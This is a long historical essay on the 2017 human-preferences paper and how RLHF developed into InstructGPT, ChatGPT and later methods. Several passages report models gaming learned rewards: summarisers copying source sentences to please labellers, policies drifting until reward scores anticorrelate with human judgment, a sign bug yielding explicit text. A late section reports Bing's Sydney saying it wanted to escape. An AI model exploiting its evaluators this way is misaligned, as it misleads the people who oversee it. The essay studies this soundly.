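To judge whether citations or praise could have singled out this paper, it helps to compare it with five other alignment papers from 2016 and 2017: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, *Logical Induction*, *Inverse Reward Design* and *AI Safety Gridworlds*. All came from well-known groups and addressed problems that their authors considered important for advanced AI.

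| Paper | What it offered | Main use since |
|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | Five research problems about accidents | Introduction to the field and source of its vocabulary |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) | A game in which a robot must help a person whose reward function it doesn't know | Theory of how machines could assist people |
| *Logical Induction* (2016) | A way to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements | Mathematical theory of reasoning |
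| *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) | A way to treat a written reward function as a clue to what its designer wanted | Research on agents that act cautiously when their goal may be wrong |
| *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) | Eight small games that test for unsafe behaviour | Quick tests of new algorithms |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was the clear early favourite among alignment papers. Amodei, Christiano and Chris Olah of Google were among its authors. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) presented it as a remedy for a debate that had been mostly "hypothetical and speculative". Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, still considered it one of the most important pieces on the subject. Toner and Acharya found that it had more citations than any other work in a cluster of 1,268 on the risks and future of AI, except Ray Kurzweil's popular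 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

Researchers use *Concrete Problems* differently from the 2017 paper, though, because it gave them names for problems. When Juric's team searched the literature, their topics included three of its five problems: reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift (a system meeting situations unlike those it trained on). Another of the five, scalable oversight, is how to train a system when people can check only a little of what it does. The 2017 paper was one attempt to solve that problem, and two of its authors had also worked on *Concrete Problems*.

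*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley, was the most prominent theoretical work on learning human goals. The Future of Life Institute listed it first among the papers relevant to long-term safety in its account of that year's NIPS. Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the robot watches an expert do a task as well as possible. In this paper, the person knows the robot is learning, and showing it how to make coffee may work better than simply making coffee. The idea became the basis of a school of research, but it didn't give engineers a training method they could apply to a large neural network.

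The most direct comparison is with *Inverse Reward Design*, presented at the same 2017 conference. *Inverse Reward Design*, by much the same Berkeley group, addressed the same problem of faulty reward functions as Christiano's paper, but it kept the written reward function and had the agent treat it as possibly wrong. For example, a designer thinking only of grass and dirt might write a reward for crossing terrain, and the robot might later meet lava. The reward function is no guide to whether to cross lava, so the robot should go around.

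The organisers gave *Inverse Reward Design* a talk, as they did for only 152 of the 679 accepted papers. Christiano's paper was among the 527 that had only a poster. Abel, an RL researcher at Brown University, left with a list of twelve papers to read, which included *Inverse Reward Design* but not *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Abel was only one of 8,000 attendees, but the choice was natural for someone who had spent the day in the RL talks. *Inverse Reward Design* has since had a respectable influence, though far less than Christiano's paper. The conference's choice of talks was a poor guide to later influence that year, since the transformer paper also had only a poster.

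*Logical Induction* had the most valuable single admirer, the machine-learning researcher whose review helped MIRI win its 2017 grant. It remains important to the few people who work on the mathematics of reasoning, but it has had little influence on how people train AI systems. Fortune's December 2017 article was about *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Its games are deliberately tiny, so they take little compute to run and are easy to understand, but their size also means researchers now have to test capable systems in other ways.

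A reader judging by early citations would therefore have picked *Concrete Problems*. The conference favoured *Inverse Reward Design*, and *Logical Induction* attracted the funding. Dewey and the pseudonymous donor, two of the people who read most widely, did better and picked out the work on human feedback before the end of the year. Judging by the authors' reputations would also have worked fairly well, but it would have led a reader to back *AI Safety Gridworlds* too, since Leike, Martic and Legg also worked on it.

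## From simulated robots to ChatGPT, and how the paper became the named origin of RLHF

Dewey and the pseudonymous donor admired the work on human feedback without seeing it applied to language, because none of the 2017 experiments involved language. Christiano and colleagues came closest in their list of earlier research, which includes a 2012 paper on dialogue control and a 2016 paper on language games. Five years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a descendant of the same method. Several of the same people worked on every stage of that development, but some of the parts that made the method work on text were still missing in June 2017.

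### A prototype that went nowhere

Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he tried the method on language almost at once. Language models seemed to him the most important place to study it, and in mid-2017 he built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI. The prototype used LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Christiano wrote that it "didn't look promising enough to scale up".

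Christiano had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018. By the end of that year he wanted an early version of amplification, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. He wrote that both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. That is roughly right for the first, which allowed at most 12 months from June 2017. OpenAI's first paper applying the method to language models came out after 27 months.

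Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was more convinced than Christiano of the value of working on language. He wanted to start with human feedback and then move on to debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own software for training large language models because OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the language model it released in 2019.

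Christiano wrote all this from memory in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, in an essay defending his work against people who thought it had done harm. He had no obvious reason to invent a failed prototype or a missed deadline. His recollection that he already saw language as the most important domain deserves more caution because it is more flattering, but it fits what Amodei told journalists in the summer of 2017, when he named writing and conversation among the goals that are hard to program.

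The essay doesn't explain why the prototype disappointed. One likely reason is that LSTM text of the time tended to become incoherent after a sentence, so people got little from comparing two paragraphs of it. With movement, people can learn to tell better from worse even when both examples are clumsy. A reward model built on the same kind of network would also have captured little of the meaning of the text it scored.

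Google researchers introduced the remedy, the transformer, in a paper posted on 12 June 2017, the same day Christiano's team posted theirs. Christiano dates his prototype to before "the release of transformers". If he meant that paper, he had tried language before his own results on robots and games were public. If he meant transformer models already trained to generate text, he could have tried it any time that summer. Either way, the only direct evidence on whether the method would work on language was discouraging, and outsiders didn't know about it.

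### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Irving's team reported its first results in September 2019, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team included Christiano, Brown and Amodei, half of the 2017 paper's authors. They started with a version of GPT-2 that has 774 million adjustable weights and gave it four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarised news articles and Reddit posts. People saw four texts at a time and picked the best, so that reading the original passage once yielded more than one comparison.

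The two style tasks needed only 5,000 such choices. Labellers preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to GPT-2's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. They also preferred the trained model 77% of the time to one trained on an automatic score for positive sentiment, which the team had derived from Amazon reviews. Like the hand-written backflip reward, the automatic score was a reasonable attempt at the goal, but people's choices conveyed it better.

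Ziegler's team used the same score to repeat a test that had troubled Reviewer 3. They had the program stand in for the human judge and compared training on its choices with training on the score itself. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 choices worked nearly as well as training on the score. Early on, training sometimes progressed faster with the reward learned from those choices than with the true one, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that the same thing had happened in the 2017 experiments. The advantage didn't last, but it appeared in a different domain and with a different RL algorithm, so the 2017 result was probably not a fluke.

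Summaries went worse, although the headline numbers were better. After 60,000 choices, labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. These results worried the team, which found that the model was copying whole sentences from the source text 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. The model was somewhat selective, usually skipping a post's opening "hi" or "hello", but labellers liked its summaries less than those from a program that always copied the first three sentences.

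Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate and quick to check, so labellers in a hurry had good reason to reward them. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. As with the false grasp, though in a milder form, the model had learned what its evaluators approved of rather than what the researchers wanted. Copying did help keep the summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries passed, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained only to imitate human summaries.

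A stranger failure came from a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This should have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a second term, which kept the text fluent. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

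In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put most of their effort into the labelling. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another. The team, which Christiano led after Irving left for DeepMind, collected 64,832 comparisons, each between two summaries. It trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights, using only Reddit posts.

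People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate those users, the figure was 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better than both, and people still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time after the team adjusted for length. The reward model, however, was biased toward longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

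The project took thousands of hours of labelling, compared with a few dozen for all the runs published in 2017, and training the larger model with RL took the equivalent of 320 days on one graphics processor. Christiano's team had been right that human feedback was practical, but the experiments with robots and games gave little indication of how much labelling and computing it would take to train something people wanted to use.

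By Christiano's account, the summarisation work made the method look ready for production, and Ryan Lowe led the effort to apply it to OpenAI's products. The result was InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow customers' instructions, using mostly requests people had sent to OpenAI's website. Summarising, which had occupied OpenAI's researchers for years, made up 4% of those requests. Almost half asked the model to write something, one of the uses Amodei had suggested to The Register in 2017.

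First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. For each of 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Finally, RL trained the language model on 31,000 further prompts using the reward model's scores, without human involvement.

Ranking several answers produces many comparisons at once. Four ranked answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, so the rankings yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These pairs carry less information than the same number of separate judgments, because each answer appears in several pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together and treated them as independent, the reward model overfitted, memorising the examples after a single pass. The overfitting stopped when the team kept all the pairs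 from each prompt together in training.

The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion weights, the same as GPT-3. Labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to the full-sized GPT-3. The RL stage for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training was more cost-effective than building a larger model. No earlier experiment in this line of work had given a company such a clear reason to adopt the method.

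InstructGPT still made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. It also said that no one could accurately predict what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. The team suspected that this second mistake arose because it had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned that preference and trained the language model to hedge too much.

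ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI announced that it had trained the chatbot with RLHF, "using the same methods as InstructGPT", apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. Researchers disagree about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, but everybody who wanted to build a rival could learn the method's name from the announcement.

### What survived from 2017 and what was new

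The core of the 2017 method was still there: human comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model and RL against it. The formula needed only small changes. When labellers chose the best of four texts, Ziegler's team divided by the sum over all four:

P(text 1 is best) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

where r₁ is the reward model's score for text 1, and so on. With scores of 3, 2, 2 and 2, the first text wins about 48% of the time. With only two texts, the formula is the one from 2017.

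| | Robots and games (2017) | GPT-2 (2019) | Reddit summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before feedback | Acts at random | Writes fluent text | Has imitated human summaries | Has imitated contractors' answers |
| Human judgment | Better of two clips | Best of four texts | Better of two summaries | Ranking of four to nine answers |
| What gets a reward | Every step | The whole text | The whole summary | The whole answer |
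| Penalty for drifting from the original model | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When people judged | Throughout training | Throughout, or all beforehand | In large batches | Mostly before RL |

The most important addition was pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict enormous amounts of ordinary text. The simulated robots had started with random movements, but GPT-2 could already produce text, so feedback only had to steer it. The reward model started as a copy of the language model, so it also benefited from pretraining. Stiennon's team tested its understanding by swapping people's roles in human-written summaries so that, for example, the wrong person apologised. The larger reward model picked the correct version 97% of the time, which a network without pretraining could not have learned to do from any feasible number of comparisons.

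From 2020 onwards, training also began with supervised examples. This was new to the language work, but Ibarz and colleagues had already combined demonstrations with comparisons for Atari games in 2018.

Moving from simulated robots to text made the RL problem simpler. In 2017 the reward model had to assign a number to every step of a clip, even though people had judged only whole clips. For text, it assigns one number at the end of the response. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that what the model writes doesn't affect the next prompt it receives. Most of what makes RL hard for a robot, such as an early stumble that causes a fall much later, therefore has no counterpart from one prompt to the next.

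The penalty for drifting came from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it for generating music and dialogue. Write x for the prompt, y for the text that the model produces and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. Let ρ(y|x) be the probability that the original model would have written y, and π(y|x) the probability under the model in training. RL then maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

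where β sets the strength of the penalty and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose training has made some summary 20 times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β = 0.1, the value that Ziegler's team used for news articles, the summary loses 0.3 points of reward. It has to be good enough to earn them back.

The best possible policy under this rule has a simple form:

π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

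The ideal policy shifts the original model's probabilities towards texts with high rewards. If two answers were equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 0.2, the ideal policy with β = 0.1 makes the better one exp(2) times as likely as the other, and so picks it 88% of the time. With β = 1, it picks the better one only 55% of the time. Without any penalty, Ziegler's model got high sentiment scores with strings of words such as "easily easily easily", which no longer formed sentences.

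Ziegler's team dropped some refinements from 2017. It used one reward model, where Christiano's team had averaged three, and its formula made no allowance for people who answer at random. It also switched the RL algorithm to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI published in July 2017, a month after the paper on human preferences. So neither the network nor the training algorithm later used for ChatGPT was available to Christiano's team when it ran the original experiments.

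### The warning about fixed comparisons

One of the 2017 findings seemed to rule out the way OpenAI later trained InstructGPT. When the team collected every comparison at the start, the Pong agent played endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that, in general, human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided ...".

The agents had reached situations that the early clips didn't cover. A paddle that moves at random in Pong loses many points and seldom wins one, so the reward model presumably learned a lot from the comparisons about losing points and very little about winning them. Once the policy could keep a rally going, the reward model still predicted rewards for its play, and the policy maximised those predictions.

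Ziegler's team heeded the warning and built a system that kept collecting new judgments during training and retrained the reward model at regular intervals. They also tried collecting all the judgments from GPT-2 samples beforehand. On the style tasks, labellers split almost evenly between the two versions. On summaries, they preferred the continuous version by 64% to 36% for Reddit posts and 65% to 35% for news. The team warned that runs vary considerably and that a similar gain on an automatic measure of summary quality might be largely noise.

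They still decided to give up continuous collection, for practical reasons. A bug in any part of the system stopped all of it. Labelling companies also had to return answers quickly, and by the time they noticed a careless worker, the reward model had often trained on that worker's choices. Ziegler's team proposed collecting comparisons in batches as a compromise, and Stiennon's team adopted the idea. Stiennon's team sent out a large set of comparisons, retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, trained a policy against the fixed reward model, and used the new policy to help produce the next set.

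Stiennon and colleagues call this "offline", but it differs from the 2017 method less than the word suggests, because people still judged the outputs of improved policies, though at longer intervals. InstructGPT departed further from the 2017 method, since most of its comparisons came from models that had only imitated contractors' answers, and relatively few from models trained with RL.

A fixed reward model could work for language models because their outputs didn't change much during training. A robot that learns to run spends its time in positions it never reached when it was only twitching. A language model writes English both before and after the feedback, so comparisons of its early texts remain relevant to its later ones.

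The penalty then keeps the two models close together. The distance between them is the average of log(π/ρ) over the texts that the new model writes, measured in nats. For descriptive continuations, Ziegler's team kept it at 6 nats. The continuations were 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the distance was a quarter of a nat per token. On average, each token was only about 1.3 times as probable under the new model as under the old one.

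Stiennon's team measured what happens as a policy moves farther from its starting point. They trained a range of policies against one fixed reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last. As the penalty weakened, people at first liked the summaries more. Then their approval fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. One of these policies had drifted 250 nats from its starting point. Its summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so it had drifted more than five nats per token, which means that each token it chose was typically about 150 times as likely as under the starting policy. It summarized almost any post with much the same rude plea for help.

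So Christiano's team had found the right cause but stated the rule too broadly. A reward model becomes unreliable when the policy moves outside the range of behavior that people have judged. Collecting new judgments can prevent that, and so can keeping the policy within that range. The second method was hardly an option for the simulated robots, which started with random twitching and could not learn to run by staying close to it.

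### How the paper got its name

The 2017 paper doesn't call its method reinforcement learning from human feedback. The closest phrase is in its review of earlier research, where Christiano and colleagues say that Knox, Stone and others had performed "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback", with an algorithm less similar to their own. The title might not have included the word "human". Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had considered using only a program's judgments, until Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

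Researchers who continued the work were slow to settle on a name or a founding paper. Ziegler's team used the term "reward learning" and credited the 2017 paper with the idea of asking people to pick the best response. A year later Stiennon's team put "human feedback" in its paper's title but gave the 2017 paper half a sentence, as part of "a related line of research" on agents in simulated environments. The team described two 2019 papers as most similar to its own work, Ziegler's and one by Florian Böhm and colleagues, who had independently trained a summariser on human ratings. It traced reward models to research on ranking search results.

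Christiano led that team and Amodei was on it, so they knew about the 2017 paper. They probably mentioned it only briefly because of their audience. In a paper about summaries, the relevant predecessors were other papers about summaries, and an Atari experiment looked remote. Anyone who judged the 2017 paper's importance by how its own authors cited it in 2020 would have rated it a minor influence.

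By March 2022 the emphasis had changed. Ouyang and colleagues used the abbreviation RLHF, cited the 2017 paper first among the sources for the technique, and wrote that it was "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games". They presented InstructGPT as part of a research programme on alignment and placed the 2017 paper first in its history. The abbreviation may be older than their paper, but they published this account of the technique's origin eight months before ChatGPT was released. Two of Ouyang's co-authors, Christiano and Leike, had also co-written the 2017 paper.

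That gave them a stake in the story, which is only partly true. The history in the InstructGPT paper begins with robots and Atari games and leaves out earlier preference-based RL. But the link between 2017 and 2022 was not made up in hindsight. The same laboratory, and some of the same people, worked on each step between them, and each team described how it had changed the previous team's method.

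After ChatGPT, independent writers gave the paper similar credit, but more cautiously. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) wrote that Christiano's team had "popularized" today's standard method and drawn the attention of deep RL researchers to learning from feedback. They traced the method to revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose, and cited Knox and Stone among those who had brought such ideas into machine learning. They listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as systems whose training depended on RLHF.

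Casper and colleagues define RLHF as any method that collects human feedback, fits a reward model to it and optimises a policy against that model. The Paris group's APRIL method of 2012 arguably meets this definition, although in its tests a program did the ranking instead of a person. The 2017 paper therefore popularised RLHF rather than inventing it.

In the April 2025 version of his textbook, Lambert calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference" for the early period, which he begins with TAMER. He notes that people often called the method "reinforcement learning from human preferences" early on, which is nearly the title of the 2017 paper. He also describes Ziegler's 2019 paper as strikingly similar to modern work, including the reward models, the penalty and the diagrams. An engineer who trains chatbots today would recognise more of the 2019 method than of the 2017 one. The 2017 paper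 has the better claim to be the origin of RLHF only if "origin" means the first time deep RL learned a hard task from people's comparisons, which is what most people who cite it seem to mean.

### What leading laboratories still use

For a while after ChatGPT's release, developers used "RLHF" for everything they did to a language model after pretraining, which they now call post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides post-training into three kinds of work: imitating good answers, learning from preferences, and RL on problems whose answers a program can check. The second kind includes RLHF in the strict sense and newer methods that each keep a different part of the 2017 design.

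| Method | Who or what judges | Separate reward model | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People compare answers | Yes | Yes |
| Direct preference optimisation | People or AI models compare answers | No | No |
| AI feedback | An AI model compares answers | Usually | Usually |
| Automatically checkable rewards | A program tests each answer | No | Yes |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, follows from the formula for the best policy under the drift penalty. That formula gives the policy if the reward is known. Turned round, it gives the reward if the policy is known: r(x, y) equals β · log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

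P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [ log(π(y₁|x)/ρ(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x)/ρ(y₂|x)) ]))

DPO keeps the human comparisons and the 1952 formula from the 2017 method but drops the reward model and RL. A developer instead adjusts the language model directly until the formula predicts people's choices.

It suited groups with little money. Lambert recalls that in 2023 many developers doubted that they needed to train on preferences at all, and that those who released their models openly could not afford to spend $100,000 to $1 million on human data. DPO caught on late that year, after somebody found that it worked with a much lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step) than usual. Since then, he writes, developers have had to train on preferences in some form to release a good model.

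AI feedback uses a model instead of human contractors to make the comparisons. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, a language model compares two answers according to a list of written principles, and a reward model learns from its choices. The 2017 experiments also used synthetic labels, but those came from a program that had access to the true score, whereas a language model can judge wrongly. The savings are large because the model can run continuously and no one has to be paid to compare answers.

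Training with automatically checkable rewards departs furthest from the paper's purpose. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, or code has tests, a program can check whether the model has succeeded. Such a program is a written reward function, which is what Christiano's team set out to replace. In April 2025, following OpenAI's o1, a model trained with RL to reason at length before it answers, Lambert considered this kind of training the main area of innovation. He expects people to see RLHF as the transitional step that led laboratories to invest in RL for large language models. If he is right, the 2017 paper helped lead to a kind of training that doesn't need human judges.

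Developers use the methods together because they suit different goals. A program can check a proof or run a test, but it can't tell whether an explanation is clear or a reply tactless. Lambert names Claude, Llama 3, Nvidia's Nemotron and the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 among the models trained with RLHF. He says the leading companies train their models in a long series of stages and keep most of the details private. It is therefore hard to establish how much weight each company gives to human comparisons, but Anthropic still paid people to make them for its 2026 models.

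## Disputes over how much the paper changed, and whether that was progress on alignment

Researchers dispute how much the 2017 paper changed, even though Anthropic still pays people to compare answers. Others might have worked out the method in time for ChatGPT, in which case the paper changed little except who gets credit. The authors wanted to make AI safer, and a successful product doesn't show that they did. Christiano addressed both doubts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, and critics replied in the comments. The most persistent was Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, and had been arguing about RLHF for two years.

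### Whether others would have built it

Christiano wrote that companies would have built RLHF without him once it mattered to their profits. In early 2023 he thought it still mattered fairly little, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder techniques could fix the obvious problems. He thought developing it early was still useful because it let safety researchers move on to the next problem and gave developers a clean method with a reward they could adjust.

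Christiano's main example was ChatGPT, which he believed John Schulman's team had built. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, specialized in RL and had moved to language models because of GPT-3. Christiano thought Schulman would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something equally good.

Habryka disagreed, and thought that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. In his view, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things, and this would be much harder to train out of them with written examples than with RLHF. He argued that if the method was bound to come, other laboratories should have had it by 2022. The only one he could name was Anthropic, which he didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half. It was closer to two and a half years, which helps his argument, because competitors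 went even longer without copying the method.

Habryka also recalled, though he said he might be misremembering, that Christiano had once doubted RLHF could have such a large commercial effect. Christiano's reasoning was that people focused on making AI more capable would already have been working on it. If Habryka remembered correctly, Christiano took other companies' lack of interest as a sign that the method wasn't worth much, when they may have overlooked it.

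The history partly supports each side. Florian Böhm's group trained a summariser on human ratings in 2019 without OpenAI, and Natasha Jaques's group had already used the penalty for drifting, so the idea was within reach of other researchers. But Böhm's work came two years after the 2017 paper, and OpenAI then paid for thousands of hours of labelling and turned the method into a product. Schulman's career doesn't settle the dispute either. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), that he hadn't been sure about language models after GPT-2 and changed direction only after GPT-3. By then Ziegler's team, also at OpenAI, had already published RLHF for language models, so nobody can tell from his account what he would have done if they hadn't.

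### How much RLHF added to ChatGPT

Habryka's premise was that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That was wrong, because OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer and considerably better model.

Comparing two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, is fairer. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model answers that people rated highest. For text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, it used RL against a reward model, as it had for InstructGPT. Christiano had seen direct comparisons on similar tasks and called the difference modest. Users in the thread disagreed with each other. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, had noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. Another had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and thought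 ChatGPT was better within hours of its release.

Such impressions are weak evidence, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. But the alternative was close to RLHF. text-davinci-002 also learned from people's judgments of its own answers, and the commenters argued at length about whether that already counted as RL. Without the 2017 paper, OpenAI might not have used a reward model, but it probably would still have asked people which answers they liked.

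Schulman led the work on ChatGPT, so his estimate is the best available. When Patel asked whether an outsider could have built it by fine-tuning OpenAI's models, Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "decently close", though not by training once on human-written answers. Even good ones are hard for a model to fit, because it might never have produced them itself. The outsider would have needed several rounds of having people edit the model's own answers and training it on the results, which Schulman said "looks a bit more like RL".

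This supports Christiano's view that good supervised training could have replaced RLHF, but the substitute would have needed the repeated cycle of output and human judgment that Christiano's team had found necessary in Pong. Schulman also thought that part of ChatGPT's advantage had nothing to do with the algorithm. The people who labelled data for the earlier models were confused about what it meant to complete a text helpfully. Everyone had some idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so labellers could judge a chatbot more consistently. Some faults also took very little data to fix. About 30 examples were enough to stop early versions from claiming that they could send an email or call a taxi.

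Imitation did less well in OpenAI's experiments on summaries, where people preferred the summaries of a model trained with RLHF to those of a model ten times its size that had only imitated Reddit users. But the Reddit users weren't writing to a high standard, and Christiano's claim was about imitating good dialogues. Developers' later choices suggest a compromise between the two positions, since many adopted direct preference optimisation, which keeps the comparisons but drops the separate reward model and the RL.

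### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

The two men also tried to quantify the damage, if there was any. Both worried that dangerous AI would arrive before anyone knew how to control it, so they measured the effect in time lost.

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF. Christiano called the figure unreasonable. He argued that so many things had influenced AI investment, including the transformer, GPT-3 and the decisions of Google's managers, that crediting each on this scale would add up to many times the actual variation in investment.

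Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, and that it could vary by about half depending on market conditions and which products took off. He attributed half of that variation to products, which left $50 billion to $125 billion. For ChatGPT to be worth $10 billion, it would have to account for 8% to 20% of this, which he thought plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

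Christiano and Habryka had been using different totals. Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, and said he would probably accept an increase of 2 to 5%. He also withdrew part of his objection, because he had implied that independent effects add up directly, when in fact their squares do. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². An effect of $10 billion is therefore less extraordinary than it sounds.

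Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, and each new employee cost $300,000 in pay and $600,000 in equipment, each company would have to find work for about 55,000 new people, when it employed only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter's own guess was $50 billion for all the major companies together, and $10 billion would be a fifth of that.

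Both men cared about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka expected the extra investment to go to companies aiming directly at AGI, which he guessed made it three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment. He also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and he worried more about the number of companies in the race than about the lost weeks.

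Both men presented these estimates as guesses, and the estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of the product's impact, which by his figures comes to four to eight weeks. Christiano would have put RLHF's share at much less than half of his one to four weeks, since he thought a chatbot trained on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The 2017 paper contained no language model, so its share must be smaller still. In a footnote he added long afterwards, Christiano guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, or a few days. He thought this put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

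Even if Habryka was right about the weeks, it isn't obvious that they were a loss. Christiano thought that the public waking up to AI might do some good, and little work to reduce the risks was going on in any given week of 2018.

### What Bing's chatbot was taken to show

A few weeks after this exchange, Habryka thought that Microsoft had run the experiment for them by launching a chatbot in its search engine Bing, using OpenAI's technology. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him (Fortune, 2023). The newspaper put the conversation on its front page, and Microsoft and OpenAI hurried to reassure the public.

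Habryka relied on a theory by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, that Microsoft had skipped RLHF because it was in a hurry and had trained Sydney only on sample conversations. If so, Sydney was the product of the next best method. Habryka called it "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had mattered a great deal after all.

Another commenter agreed with Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, and thought supervised training on highly rated answers could have done much better. Sydney kept repeating itself. According to this commenter, even text-davinci-002 and Google's early-2022 chatbot LaMDA didn't do this, and neither had been trained with RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, its failures would still be much worse than ChatGPT's.

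A further comment suggested that Habryka and Christiano could both be right, because RLHF might improve a chatbot's typical answer only slightly while making its worst answers much rarer. Christiano's comparisons measured the typical answer, but a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares more about the worst answers, especially when strangers are trying to provoke them.

All of this assumes that Sydney had no RLHF, and the evidence for that is mixed. Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* relayed a report that OpenAI had been concerned about weird answers from the unreleased GPT-4. The report fits Gwern's account of a rushed launch but doesn't specify which kind of training was missing. By March a Microsoft manager was saying that updated versions of the chatbot had been trained with RLHF, which leaves open whether the February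 version had. A later account, based largely on Microsoft's side of the story, says the February version had too.

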